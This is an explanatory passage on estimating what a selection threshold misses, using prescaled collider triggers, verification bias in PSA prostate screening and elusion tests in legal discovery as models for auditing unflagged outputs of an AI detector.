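Many triggers look for jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and accept an event if a jet's momentum across the beam reaches a threshold. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) gives a threshold of 420 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) for the main single-jet trigger, which stores every event it accepts, about 42 a second. Jets with less momentum are far more common, and the ATLAS triggers for them each store only a random fraction of the events they accept. This is called prescaling or downscaling, and a prescale of $n$ gives each accepted event a $1/n$ chance of being stored. ATLAS sets the prescales so that each of the lower single-jet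 triggers stores between one and four events a second. For the very lowest thresholds, the first stage picks crossings entirely at random. CMS, another LHC experiment, also prescales some of its triggers, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026).

Prescaling is sub-threshold sampling in several bands. An event above 420 GeV has a selection probability of one, and an event in a lower band has a smaller probability that the physicists chose and recorded. They keep the smallest fraction of the most common events, so every band yields a usable number of events and none takes up all the storage.

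### Raw and actual trigger bits

Several triggers may accept the same event, each with its own prescale. *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis* (Lendermann, Haller and colleagues, 2009) explains how to weight such events. It starts from two bits for every trigger $i$ and event $j$. The raw bit $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the event meets the trigger's conditions. The actual bit $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the event also passes the prescaling, which keeps on average one in $d_i$ of the events that meet those conditions.

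For an AI detector, the raw bit records whether a version would flag an output, and the actual bit records whether that flag led to a review. The two bits are identical under a plain flag threshold, but they differ once reviewers read only a sample of some category.

Raw bits also help measure a trigger's efficiency, the share of relevant events that meet its conditions. Physicists can't measure this on events the trigger itself selected, because all of them meet its conditions. Instead, they take events stored by a second, independent trigger and count how many also have the first trigger's raw bit set. If they used the actual bit, a trigger with a downscale factor of 50 would give them only a fiftieth as many positive cases. The FASER experiment records both kinds of bit in each event's data packet, as *The trigger and data acquisition system of the FASER experiment* (2021) describes.

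### Three ways to combine triggers

Suppose an experiment has jet triggers at 100, 200 and 400 GeV with downscale factors of 1,000, 50 and 1. An event with a 250 GeV jet sets the raw bits of the 100 GeV and 200 GeV triggers. The event's weight depends on how the physicists combine the triggers.

In the *division method*, physicists divide the events by a measured property, such as jet momentum, and use only one trigger in each region. Between 200 and 400 GeV, they would use the 200 GeV trigger, because it stores the most events there, and give each event it stored a weight of 50.

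The *exclusion method* uses raw bits instead. Among the triggers whose raw bit is set, the physicists choose the one with the smallest downscale factor. If that trigger's actual bit is also set, the event gets that factor as its weight. Otherwise, they discard the event, even if another trigger stored it. In this example, the weight is again 50. The two methods differ when triggers respond to different things, such as jets and muons, and no single measured property can divide the events between them.

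The *inclusion method* uses every event that at least one trigger stored. If the downscaling decisions are independent, the probability of storing event $j$ in run $k$ is

$$P_{jk} = 1 - \prod_i\left(1 - \frac{r_{ij}}{d_{ik}}\right),$$

where a run is a period of stable operation and $d_{ik}$ is the downscale factor of trigger $i$ in that run. Each factor in the product is the chance that one trigger fails to store the event, so the product is the chance that all of them fail. For the 250 GeV event, $P = 1 - 0.999 \times 0.98 = 0.02098$, and the weight is 47.7.

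The exclusion method discards some stored events. Keeping them all, and giving each the weight of whichever trigger stored it, would count events that both triggers can store almost twice on average. The 200 GeV trigger stores such an event with probability 0.02 and a weight of 50, which already contributes one event on average. The probability that only the 100 GeV trigger stores it is 0.00098, and the weight of 1,000 adds another 0.98. An operator who runs a random audit alongside other review queues can make the same mistake by weighting audited outputs by the audit rate alone.

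The inclusion method always has the smallest statistical error of the three, though often not by much. Lendermann and colleagues show that with two triggers that accept all the relevant events, it reduces the error by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$, and reaches that maximum only if both downscale factors are large and similar. In the jet example, the 100 GeV trigger adds only about 5% to the number of events in the band.

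The gain also depends on the triggers' downscaling decisions being independent. Some experiments downscale with a counter that stores every tenth qualifying event. If two triggers accept the same events and their counters run in step, they store the same tenth, so the true probability of storing an event is 0.1. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.19, so the estimate is just over half the true number. Lendermann and colleagues recommend random downscaling, which ATLAS now uses. By default, ATLAS draws the random decisions separately for each trigger, though it can also link them on purpose.

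Triggers can also be correlated because they respond to similar features. *A Novel in situ Trigger Combination Method* (Buzatu, Warburton and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem in a search for the Higgs boson that used three overlapping triggers at CDF, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago. The method uses an event's measured properties to calculate how likely each trigger was to store it, then selects the trigger with the highest probability. It keeps the event only if that trigger did store it. Because the choice never depends on which triggers fired, the correlations do not need to be known.

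In a simulated sample of Higgs events, this method retained only 1 to 2% fewer events than the inclusion method, while any single trigger retained about 20 to 35% fewer than the combination. The inclusion figure assumes independent triggers, which these were not, so the actual difference between the two methods is uncertain. An operator with several review channels can likewise decide from the output alone which channel should count, before looking at which channel sent the output to an expert.

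The division method is still in use. In *Measurement of inclusive dijet cross-sections in proton-proton collisions* (2025), the ATLAS Collaboration measured how often collisions produce pairs of jets, using data from 2015 to 2018 and triggers with thresholds from 60 to 420 GeV. It assigned each trigger a range of leading-jet momentum in which the trigger was 99.5% efficient, and weighted the events by the prescale. The paper cites Lendermann and colleagues for this strategy. The measurement covers pair masses from 240 GeV to almost 10,000 GeV, although ATLAS stored every qualifying event only for the highest threshold.

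### Why averaged weights have a smaller error

Experiments change their prescales often. As collisions become less frequent during a session, ATLAS can afford to store a larger fraction of the common events. An event's weight can then reflect either the prescale in its own run or an average over all runs. In the inclusion method, the averaged weight is

$$w_j = \frac{\sum_k L_k}{\sum_k L_k P_{jk}},$$

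where $L_k$ is the integrated luminosity of run $k$, a measure of how many collisions it provided. This is one divided by the pooled selection probability, with luminosity in place of the number of outputs, and it rests on the same theorem as pooling fixed advertising rules.

Lendermann and colleagues estimate the statistical error of a weighted count as $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. This includes chance variation in how many events occur, so even storing all $N$ events leaves an error of $\sqrt{N}$. For a given number of events and total weight, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal. For example, two events with weights of 1 and 3 give a sum of squares of 10, while two with weights of 2 give 8.

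Averaging the weights across runs can greatly reduce the error. Take two runs with equal luminosity and 10,000 qualifying events each, one with a downscale factor of 1 and the other with a factor of 100. The experiment stores 10,000 events from the first and about 100 from the second. With separate weights for each run, the estimate is 20,000 with an error of about 1,005, nearly all of it from the hundred events with a weight of 100. With the averaged weight, every event has a weight of $2/(1 + 0.01) = 1.98$, and the estimate is still 20,000 but the error is only 199. If both runs produce the same kinds of event, an event from the heavily downscaled run is no more informative than one from the other run, so it doesn't need a larger weight.

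Lendermann and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of 20 runs, half with downscale factors between 1 and 5 and half with factors around 100. Both kinds of weight reproduced the original distribution, but the averaged weights gave a much smoother curve.

Averaging the weights gives a smaller error but assumes that there is no drift between runs. Suppose the heavily downscaled run actually had 20,000 qualifying events at the same luminosity. Separate weights still give the correct total of 30,000, because every event had a known, positive chance of being stored in its own run. The averaged weights give about 20,200. Physicists can usually assume no drift in the collisions themselves, because the laws of physics do not change between runs, although beam and instrument conditions do. There is no similar reason to assume that an AI system's users and failures stay the same.

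An operator who samples below the threshold in every period can therefore use either kind of weight, and should prefer separate ones when drift seems likely. With hard thresholds alone, the operator has to average, because only averaging can cover the scores below a period's threshold.

### When a trigger's definition changes

The averaged weight requires $P_{jk}$ for every run, including runs in which event $j$ did not occur. For an event recorded in run 3, this means knowing whether the trigger would also have fired on it in run 17. The raw bit from run 3 also applies to run 17 if the trigger's definition is the same in both runs, but not if its threshold or algorithm changed in between. For methods that rely on raw bits, Lendermann and colleagues therefore allow averaged weights only while the definitions of all the triggers involved stay fixed. They note that experiments can change downscale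 factors freely, but advise against redefining triggers frequently.

Experiments redefine their triggers over the years. One of the three CDF triggers selected events with missing energy, an imbalance that suggests an undetected particle such as a neutrino. Its first version required at least 25, 25 and 45 GeV of missing energy at three successive stages, and its second required 28, 35 and 40 GeV. An event with 26, 40 and 50 GeV passes only the first version, and one with 30, 36 and 42 GeV passes only the second. Each version therefore selects events that the other misses, which can't happen with two thresholds on a single score. The same trigger also had a bug early on, and Buzatu and colleagues treated it as non-existent for that period. The same treatment is sensible for any detector version whose rule in force is unknown.

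One remedy is to split the data at each redefinition and weight each part separately. At a collider, this loses some precision but usually little coverage, because prescaled triggers still sample the lower energies in each part. A log with only hard thresholds loses much more coverage. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.9 and then 0.6, pooling gave an estimate of 600 failures. Splitting gives 200 for the first half and 300 for the second, or 500 in total, because the first half has no labels for scores between 0.6 and 0.9. Splitting is safe under drift because it doesn't use labels from the second half to fill that gap, as pooling does.

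The other remedy replaces the raw bit with a known efficiency. Physicists define a fixed region in terms of properties that they measure precisely after storage, such as the final value of a jet's momentum. Lendermann and colleagues set an "expected bit" $x_{ij}$ to 1 if event $j$ lies in the region for trigger $i$, and write $\epsilon_{ik}(q_j)$ for the trigger's efficiency in run $k$ on events with properties $q_j$. If the efficiencies are independent, the storage probability becomes

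$$P_{jk} = 1 - \prod_i\left(1 - \frac{x_{ij}\,\epsilon_{ik}(q_j)}{d_{ik}}\right).$$

The trigger's definition can change from run to run as long as the region stays the same and someone has measured the efficiency for each definition. At CDF, the second stage of one trigger had no requirement in the early data, so it passed everything. It later had a threshold and passed almost nothing at low missing energy. Over the whole dataset, its efficiency at low missing energy was close to 0.6, an intermediate value that came entirely from the rule change.

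### A smaller error from the same events

Lendermann and colleagues use two triggers to show that known efficiencies can also reduce the statistical error. Trigger A accepts every relevant event but has a downscale factor of 10. Trigger B has a downscale factor of 1, so it stores everything it accepts, but its efficiency is 0.5. Let $N$ be the original number of events.

With raw bits, the events fall into two groups. Half of them set B's raw bit, and the experiment stores all of these with a weight of 1. The other half can enter only through A, which stores a tenth of them, or $N/20$ events, with a weight of 10. The squared error is

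$$\frac{N}{2}\cdot 1^2 + \frac{N}{20}\cdot 10^2 = 5.5\,N,$$

so the error is about $2.35\sqrt{N}$. The few events that only A stored account for ten elevenths of the squared error.

With the efficiency in place of B's raw bit, every event has the same storage probability,

$$P = \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{20} = 0.55.$$

Each of the $0.55N$ stored events gets a weight of $1/0.55 = 1.82$, and the error falls to $\sqrt{N/0.55}$, or about $1.35\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 original events, the error is 135 instead of 235. Both calculations use the same stored events, but in this one the events that B accepted also represent those it missed, which were otherwise represented only by the few that A caught.

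This is valid only if the events B missed resemble the ones it accepted, as they often do in a collider. A trigger has very little time and measures energy coarsely, so measurement error can put two events with the same true energy on opposite sides of its threshold. The trigger's efficiency rises smoothly from zero to one as a function of the precise energy that physicists calculate later. Where the efficiency is 0.5, random measurement error largely determines which events pass.

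A flag threshold acts on the same score that appears in the log, so a detector version's efficiency as a function of that score jumps from zero to one at the threshold. An efficiency of 0.5 can then only mean that half of the outputs score above the threshold. Putting the step into the formula gives $P = 1$ above the threshold and $P = 0.1$ below it, so the weights are 1 and 10 again and the error returns to $2.35\sqrt{N}$.

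Using the average efficiency would bias the result. Suppose 5,000 outputs above the threshold include 1,000 failures, and 5,000 below it include 100. Experts read everything above the threshold and a random tenth of the rest, where they find about 10 failures. The correct weights give $1{,}000 + 10 \times 10 = 1{,}100$ failures. A uniform weight of 1.82, the inverse of the average efficiency, gives 1,836. Adding the estimated failures to the estimated non-failures exposed a hard threshold earlier, but it would not expose this bias because the uniform weights still add up to 10,000 outputs.

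An exception arises if the detector behaves randomly. A language model used as a judge may score the same output 0.88 on one run and 0.91 on the next. With a threshold of 0.9, an output that passes in 30% of repeated runs had a selection probability of about 0.3, so its weight is about 3.3. The randomness must be real, and an operator can measure it by rerunning the judge on the outputs that experts have read. It helps only near the threshold, because an output that typically scores 0.2 may never pass.

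### Recomputing each version's decision

Treating an old scoring model like a trigger with a measured efficiency can give the wrong failure count. The old model was also built to detect failures, so the outputs it flagged probably differ from those it passed over, even among outputs with the same new score. Suppose it flagged half of the 1,000 outputs that a new model scores at 0.7, and that 10% of the flagged half are failures but only 2% of the other half are. There are 60 failures in all, but counting each of the 50 reviewed failures twice, because half the outputs were flagged, gives 100. Physicists have to look for this problem too. Buzatu and colleagues checked whether their trigger efficiencies depended on properties they had left out, and allowed for a 3% uncertainty as a result.

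Running the old model itself avoids the need for this assumption, which is why pooling across scoring models requires every version's decision on every labelled output, including versions retired before the output existed and versions introduced after it. These decisions must be logged or recomputable. Computing the weights does not require decisions on unlabelled outputs, so the example with two thresholds needs them for 3,000 outputs instead of 100,000.

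If only the threshold changed, the recorded score is enough. For other changes, the operator needs the equivalent of physicists' raw trigger bits. Some trigger systems stop checking once one trigger has accepted an event, and others abandon a trigger as soon as an early stage rejects the event. This saves computing time but leaves some raw bits unknown. Lendermann and colleagues recommend filling them in later, which requires the original selection code, the event's data, and the calibration constants in use at the time. An AI monitor that runs a small classifier first and sends only some outputs to a larger model also leaves missing decisions that need to be filled in.

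ATLAS also records which configuration was in use. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) describes three stored keys that together retrieve a past configuration, one for the list of triggers and two for the prescales. For an AI detector, the equivalent record would include the model's weights, any prompt, the threshold, and any context the detector saw besides the output, such as the user's earlier messages. A detector that relies on another company's hosted model is harder to preserve. Once the provider withdraws that model, nobody can use it to score later outputs, and the operator may have to split the log at that point.

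Physicists also recompute decisions by applying new triggers to old events. For this purpose, ATLAS collects a special sample of about a million events in roughly an hour, combining a range of first-stage triggers with purely random selection. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) explains that one weight per event undoes the prescales and restores the spectrum that an unselected sample would have. In *Configuration, Performance, and Commissioning of the ATLAS b-jet Triggers* (2025), physicists ran two classifiers for a particular type of jet on such a sample to predict how many events each would accept, before either had selected any of the coming data. At the setting they chose, the newer classifier's predicted rate was about 5% better than the older one's.

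### The cost of sampling low energies

From 2015 to 2018, ATLAS devoted about 15% of the output of its software stage to support triggers, which are typically prescaled and are used to measure efficiencies, estimate backgrounds and monitor the instrument. This is a useful benchmark for how much capacity a large experiment will set aside to measure its own selection, but the percentage does not transfer directly to expert review. A collider stores thousands of events every second, so even a small share of its capacity produces a large sample. In the original example, 15% of the experts' workload would be 150 random reviews, which would find, on average, fewer than one of the 413 hidden failures.

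ATLAS also covers low energies by storing less about each event. For some analyses it keeps only a summary of about 4.5 kilobytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for a full event. Toffolin reports that this allowed rates of up to 6,000 events a second in 2022, and it means ATLAS can avoid large prescales on these low-energy jets. The summary relies on the trigger's quick reconstruction, so physicists check it against the full reconstruction, and the jet measurements agree to within 2% over the range of interest. In the AI monitoring equivalent, less specialised reviewers would briefly check many unflagged outputs, and experts would reread a random sample of them. The sample has to include outputs that passed the quick check, because otherwise the check would become another threshold with nothing sampled below it.

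## Prostate screening: what biopsies below the threshold revealed

In physics, sampling below a threshold uses some storage space, but in medicine it can mean putting healthy people through an unpleasant procedure. For many years, doctors screening for prostate cancer rarely did it. Screening starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate produces. Doctors usually recommended a biopsy, in which a needle removes small samples of tissue, only if a man's PSA exceeded 4.0 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). According to Relias Media's *Can We Reassure Elderly Men with Normal PSA Levels?*, about 90% of men aged 50 to 92 have a PSA of 4.0 or less.

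In this example, PSA is the score, 4.0 is the flag threshold, and a biopsy is the expert review. In 2003, researchers used screening records to estimate how many cancers the threshold missed. A year later, investigators in a large trial published biopsy results from men with low PSA levels, which can be used to check the estimate.

### Verification bias

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Verification bias arises when the test result influences who gets the definitive check and researchers judge the test only on people who got it. If no man below 4.0 has a biopsy, every known cancer lies above 4.0, so the threshold's measured sensitivity is 100% however many cancers it misses.

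Usually a few people with negative results do get the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

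The biopsies found 55 cancers, and 50 of those patients had an abnormal scan, so the sensitivity appears to be 91%. The specificity appears to be 58% (35 out of 60). But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans.

The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983, and in this example it amounts to importance weighting. Each biopsy after an abnormal scan counts as 100/75 = 1.33 patients, and each biopsy after a normal scan counts as ten. This gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%, so the scan misses many cancers but raises few false alarms, the opposite of what the raw figures suggest.

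However, the 40 patients with normal scans were not a random sample. If doctors picked them because of worrying symptoms, the correction overstates the number of missed cancers.

The corrected sensitivity also depends on very few cases. It would be 63% with four cancers among those 40 patients instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none.

### The 2003 correction

Punglia, D'Amico and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to PSA in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2003. Of the 6,691 screened men in their records, 705 (11%) had a biopsy. They assumed that a man's chance of having a biopsy depended only on his PSA and other recorded facts, so the men who had biopsies could represent men who were alike in those respects but had not had one.

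Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman (2013), in *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer*, report the results for men under 60:

| Men under 60 | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a cut-off of 4.1 | 43% | 18% |
| False positive rate at 4.1 | 22% | 2% |
| Area under the curve | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well PSA ranks men across all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it, so random ranking would give 0.5. On the corrected figures, the usual cut-off missed 82% of cancers in younger men, although PSA separated those with and without cancer quite well. In older men, the cut-off missed an estimated 65%.

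The good ranking depends heavily on the few biopsies at the lowest PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers assume that about half of the 4,556 screened men under 60, some 2,300, had a PSA below 0.9. They infer from the published tables and graphs that no biopsy in this group found cancer. If a single biopsy had, the corrected sensitivity at 0.9 would have fallen from 100% to about 80%, and the AUC from 0.86 to 0.78.

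The usual measures of uncertainty reflect little of this problem. Many of them recompute an estimate on random resamples of the data, but if the data include no cancer below 0.9, no resample will either. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUC of 0.75. About 10% had the definitive check, mostly people with high test results. Five repetitions, each with the same people but a new draw of who was checked, gave corrected AUCs from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC was nearly right on average, but about as imprecise as the AUC from a fully checked study of only 100 people.

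Cronin and Vickers do describe a heart study in which the correction was stable. It included 32 missed cases, and the corrected sensitivity was 65%. With 25 missed cases it would have been 68%, and with 40 it would have been 62%. The correction therefore needs a reasonable number of known misses, and a screening threshold is designed to leave few. They also advise against producing corrected estimates for PSA levels at which no man has a biopsy, where the overlap condition fails.

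### The Prevention Trial

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. It ran from 1993 to 2003 at 221 centres in the United States and enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or older. All had a PSA of 3.0 or less and a normal rectal examination at the start, and 9,459 received a placebo.

For seven years, the men had an annual PSA test and examination, and doctors recommended a biopsy if the PSA exceeded 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. At the end, they recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA. If everyone had agreed, each man would have had a selection probability of one.

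Coltman, Crawford and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level*, analysed 2,950 men in the placebo group who had the final biopsy and had never had a PSA above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. Under the usual rule, none of them would have had a biopsy. The biopsies found cancer in 449 (15.2%).

| PSA (ng/mL) | Men with cancer |
|---|---|
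| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.1% |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 17.0% |
| 2.1 to 3.0 | 23.9% |
| 3.1 to 4.0 | 26.9% |

The cancer rate rises steadily with PSA, and the table shows no safe level. Most of the 449 cancers looked fairly harmless under the microscope, but pathologists classed 67 (14.9%) as high-grade, meaning a score of at least 7 on the Gleason scale, which rates how aggressive the tissue looks. The high-grade share was 12.5% of cancers in the lowest PSA band and 25.0% in the highest. Multiplying these shares by the cancer rates gives a high-grade cancer in about 0.8% of men in the lowest band and 6.7% in the highest.

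The harm from these hidden cancers has to be measured separately from their number. *Empirical estimates of prostate cancer overdiagnosis by age and prostate-specific antigen* gives a 12.2% rate of cancer on trial biopsies for men with a PSA below 1.0. The corresponding risks are 4.5% for a clinical diagnosis and 0.2% for death from the disease. An operator who samples unflagged outputs will likewise want experts to record how serious each failure is, because most hidden failures could be trivial.

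*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) extended the analysis to placebo-group men at all PSA levels. Of 8,575 men with the necessary tests, 5,587 had at least one biopsy during the trial, and 1,225 of these (21.9%) had cancer. The last three columns below apply the reported percentages to 1,000 men with the same cancer rate, so 219 have cancer.

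| Cut-off (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% | 183 | 36 | 477 |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% | 115 | 104 | 215 |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% | 71 | 148 | 104 |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% | 45 | 174 | 48 |

For men under 60, the 2003 correction gave a sensitivity of 18% at a cut-off of 4.1, close to the trial's 20.5%. But the men in the trial were older, and the correction's figure for older men was 35%. The corrected AUC of 0.86 was far above the trial's, which was 0.678 overall and 0.699 for men under 70.

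The main difference is where the hidden cancers lay. Sensitivity at 4.1 depends only on how many cancers are below the cut-off, whereas the AUC also depends on how far below it they are. The correction had no known cancers below a PSA of 0.9 in men under 60, while about a sixth of the cancers in the trial occurred in men with a PSA below 1.1. Cronin and Vickers estimate that, at the trial's rates, the 2,300 men with a PSA below 0.9 in the earlier data would include well over 100 cancers. The true number may be lower because these men were younger, but a single cancer was enough to change the result noticeably.

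The trial excluded men who already had a PSA above 3.0, probably including many whose cancers would have been easiest to flag. The sensitivity of a 4.1 cut-off may therefore be higher than 20.5% among men having their first test. PSA also performed better for dangerous cancers than for cancer overall, with an AUC of 0.782 for a Gleason score of at least 7 and 0.827 for a score of at least 8.

### Would a threshold of 2.5 have been enough?

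Some doctors wanted a lower threshold anyway. Catalona, who also co-wrote the 2003 correction, argued in *Lowering PSA Threshold to 2.6 Is Sound Practice* (2003) that most men between 2.6 and 4.0 would eventually reach 4.0. Critics replied that the change would double the number of biopsies with little effect on the number of cancers that needed treatment. Ian Thompson, who led the trial's study of low PSA levels, similarly warned in the National Cancer Institute's *Some Men with Low PSAs Have Prostate Cancer* (2004) that a lower threshold would increase the risks of overdiagnosis and overtreatment.

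A lower threshold would have shown that a PSA below 4.0 does not rule out cancer, because about a quarter of the men just below 4.0 had it, but not how many cancers it still missed. On the trial's figures, a cut-off of 3.1 misses 67.8% of cancers and a cut-off of 2.1 misses 47.4%, so a cut-off of 2.5 misses a share between the two.

Lowering the biopsy threshold to 2.5 would also have given a misleading sensitivity for the old threshold of 4.1. Suppose doctors biopsy every man with a PSA of 2.1 or above and nobody below. They find 115 cancers per 1,000 men, 45 of them in men at or above 4.1, so the old threshold appears to catch 39% of cancers. If they biopsy only from 3.1 upwards, it appears to catch 64%. A biopsy threshold of 2.5 would give a figure between the two, which is closer to the trial's 20.5% than the original 100% was, but still two to three times as high. The sensitivity of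 the new threshold would again come out at 100%.

Extending the trend from some PSA bands to fill in the rest can give inaccurate cancer rates. A straight line through the two highest bands below 4.0 would predict a rate of about 17% in the lowest band, where the trial found 6.6%.

Cronin and Vickers used simulations to compare a low threshold with a small sample from across the range of test results. In one version, 60% of the 5,000 people had the definitive check, but almost none came from the lowest 40% of test results. In the other, only 10% had it, with chances ranging from 6.4% in the lowest tenth to 14.4% in the highest. The true AUC was 0.75 in both.

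| | About 3,000 checks, mostly above a cut-off | About 500 checks, spread over all results |
|---|---|---|
| Average corrected AUC | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Middle 95% of estimates | 0.552 to 0.819 | 0.677 to 0.820 |
| 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value | 67% | 93% |

The spread-out sample needed a sixth as many checks as lowering the threshold, and its estimates varied about half as much and were closer to the truth on average. This is strong evidence against lowering a threshold to measure what it misses, although a lower threshold may still be worthwhile for finding and treating more cancers.

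Adding a second test has a similar limitation. In the IP1-PROSTAGRAM screening study, men had a biopsy if their PSA, their imaging or both were positive. Men who were negative on every test had no biopsy, so they correspond to the region still uncovered after pooling several scoring models. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* reports that correcting for the missing biopsies raised the estimated specificity of every test but left the sensitivities much the same.

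Waiting for missed cancers to cause symptoms costs less than doing biopsies, but it reveals only some of those cancers. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* used population screening data to estimate the test's sensitivity at a cut-off of 4. The estimate was 86.3% when based on the cancers that emerged between screening rounds, and fell to 55.4% after allowing for cancers that had not yet caused symptoms. The lower estimate is still well above the trial's figure, partly because a biopsy can find cancers that would never cause symptoms. User complaints about an AI system likewise reveal only the failures that users notice and report.

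### Men who never had a biopsy

Only 65.2% of the trial's 8,575 men had a biopsy, which left 2,988 without one. Because the men could refuse, their decisions may have reintroduced some of the selection that the design was meant to remove.

*Biases in Recommendations for and Acceptance of Prostate Biopsy Significantly Affect Assessment* (Tangen, Goodman and colleagues, 2016) compared the placebo group of the Prevention Trial with that of SELECT, a later trial that left the decision to biopsy to doctors and patients. *Matching up cancer risk with reality* (2016), from Fred Hutch, the cancer centre where several of these researchers worked, reports that among men with the same PSA, younger, healthier, better educated and married men were more likely to have a biopsy, as were men with a family history of prostate cancer. Overweight men, smokers and diabetics were less likely to have one.

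These habits changed what researchers concluded about the disease. Healio's *Understanding of prostate cancer risk factors may be flawed due to study* (2016) reports that a family history multiplied the odds of a cancer diagnosis by 2.2 in SELECT but by only 1.41 in the Prevention Trial group used for comparison. Men who took statins, which lower cholesterol, appeared to have a reduced risk in SELECT, but Fred Hutch reports no such association in the Prevention Trial. The apparent reduction may reflect which men had biopsies.

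The trial's researchers answered the objection with their own correction. Bradley and colleagues report that the AUC was 0.682 among men with biopsies and 0.678 after adjustment for the men without. The adjustment could use only recorded facts, so men may still have refused biopsies for unrecorded reasons connected with cancer. But it used far more data than the 2003 correction, including roughly 200 cancers in men with a PSA below 1.1, so one cancer more or less would hardly have changed the result.

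Worst-case bounds on the cancer rate require no adjustment for missing biopsies. Of the 3,568 men who had stayed at or below 4.0 and were eligible for the final biopsy, 2,950 (83%) had it. The rate among all eligible men would be 12.6% if none of the other 618 had cancer and 29.9% if all of them did. Even the lower bound is too high for cancer to be considered rare below 4.0.

The trial's labels later helped to correct other data. In *Variations in prostate biopsy recommendation and acceptance confound evaluation of risk factors*, Barrington, Goodman and colleagues (2019) used a risk calculator built from the Prevention Trial to estimate the probability of cancer in SELECT participants whose screening results suggested cancer but who had no biopsy. With these estimates included, an earlier link between body mass index and prostate cancer in African American men disappeared. They point out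 that adding characteristics such as weight to a statistical model would not have solved the problem, because men with undiagnosed cancer would still count as healthy.

A planned sample of AI outputs can also end up with missing labels, because reviewers may skip long transcripts, run out of time on difficult cases, or lack permission to open a customer's files. An output's selection probability is then its chance of entering the sample multiplied by the chance that someone finishes the review, and the operator knows only the first.

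In the original example, 413 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs are failures, and each unflagged output has a 1% chance of being sampled. Suppose reviewers finish 65% of the sampled outputs. Weighting each labelled failure by 100 gives an average estimate of 268 hidden failures. Dividing by 0.65 brings the average back to 413, but only if reviewers are as likely to finish reviewing failures as other outputs. If failures take longer to check and reviewers finish only 40% of them, the adjusted estimate averages 254, and the error can't be detected from the finished reviews.

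The operator can fix this by drawing a second random sample from the unfinished reviews and making sure experts complete all of that sample. If it includes a third of the roughly 350 unfinished outputs, each output in it gets a weight of 300, while the outputs finished the first time keep a weight of 100. Starting with a smaller sample that the experts have time to finish would avoid the problem.

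## Document review: why the excluded pile has to be sampled

The minimum size of a random sample depends on what the operator wants to rule out. Lawyers and researchers face the same question when software decides which documents they read.

In legal discovery, each side of a lawsuit has to hand over documents relevant to the case. There may be hundreds of thousands of emails, so lawyers run a keyword search or a trained classifier and read only the documents it selects. In systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a research question, software ranks thousands of abstracts by predicted relevance, and researchers stop reading at some point. In both cases, the documents people read correspond to flagged outputs, and the rest form an excluded pile that nobody opens.

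People who see only the selected documents can badly overestimate how many of the relevant ones they have found. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found 20% on average, according to Grossman and Cormack's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020). This percentage, called recall, is the same quantity as the sensitivity of a medical test. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake such a high figure for a sign of high recall. A detector whose flags are mostly correct can give an operator the same false confidence.

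### The elusion test

An elusion test uses a random sample of the excluded pile, which lawyers call the null set. Reviewers label the sampled documents, and the share that are relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying this rate by the size of the pile gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed. In detector terms, this is sub-threshold sampling with the same selection probability for every excluded item.

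The elusion test is well established. The e-Discovery Team blog post *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes *City of Rockford*, a 2018 case in which a court required the test even though the parties had agreed on a plain keyword search. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* (2026) defines the elusion rate for a current AI tool that scores documents for relevance.

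In a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius searched the emails of five people and left 590,706 documents in the null set, the documents its search did not return. It sampled 2,397 of these and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed another search term, which returned 28 documents from the null set, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro, the special master appointed by the court to settle such disputes, concluded in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that the 28 documents raised questions about the test's reliability, and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

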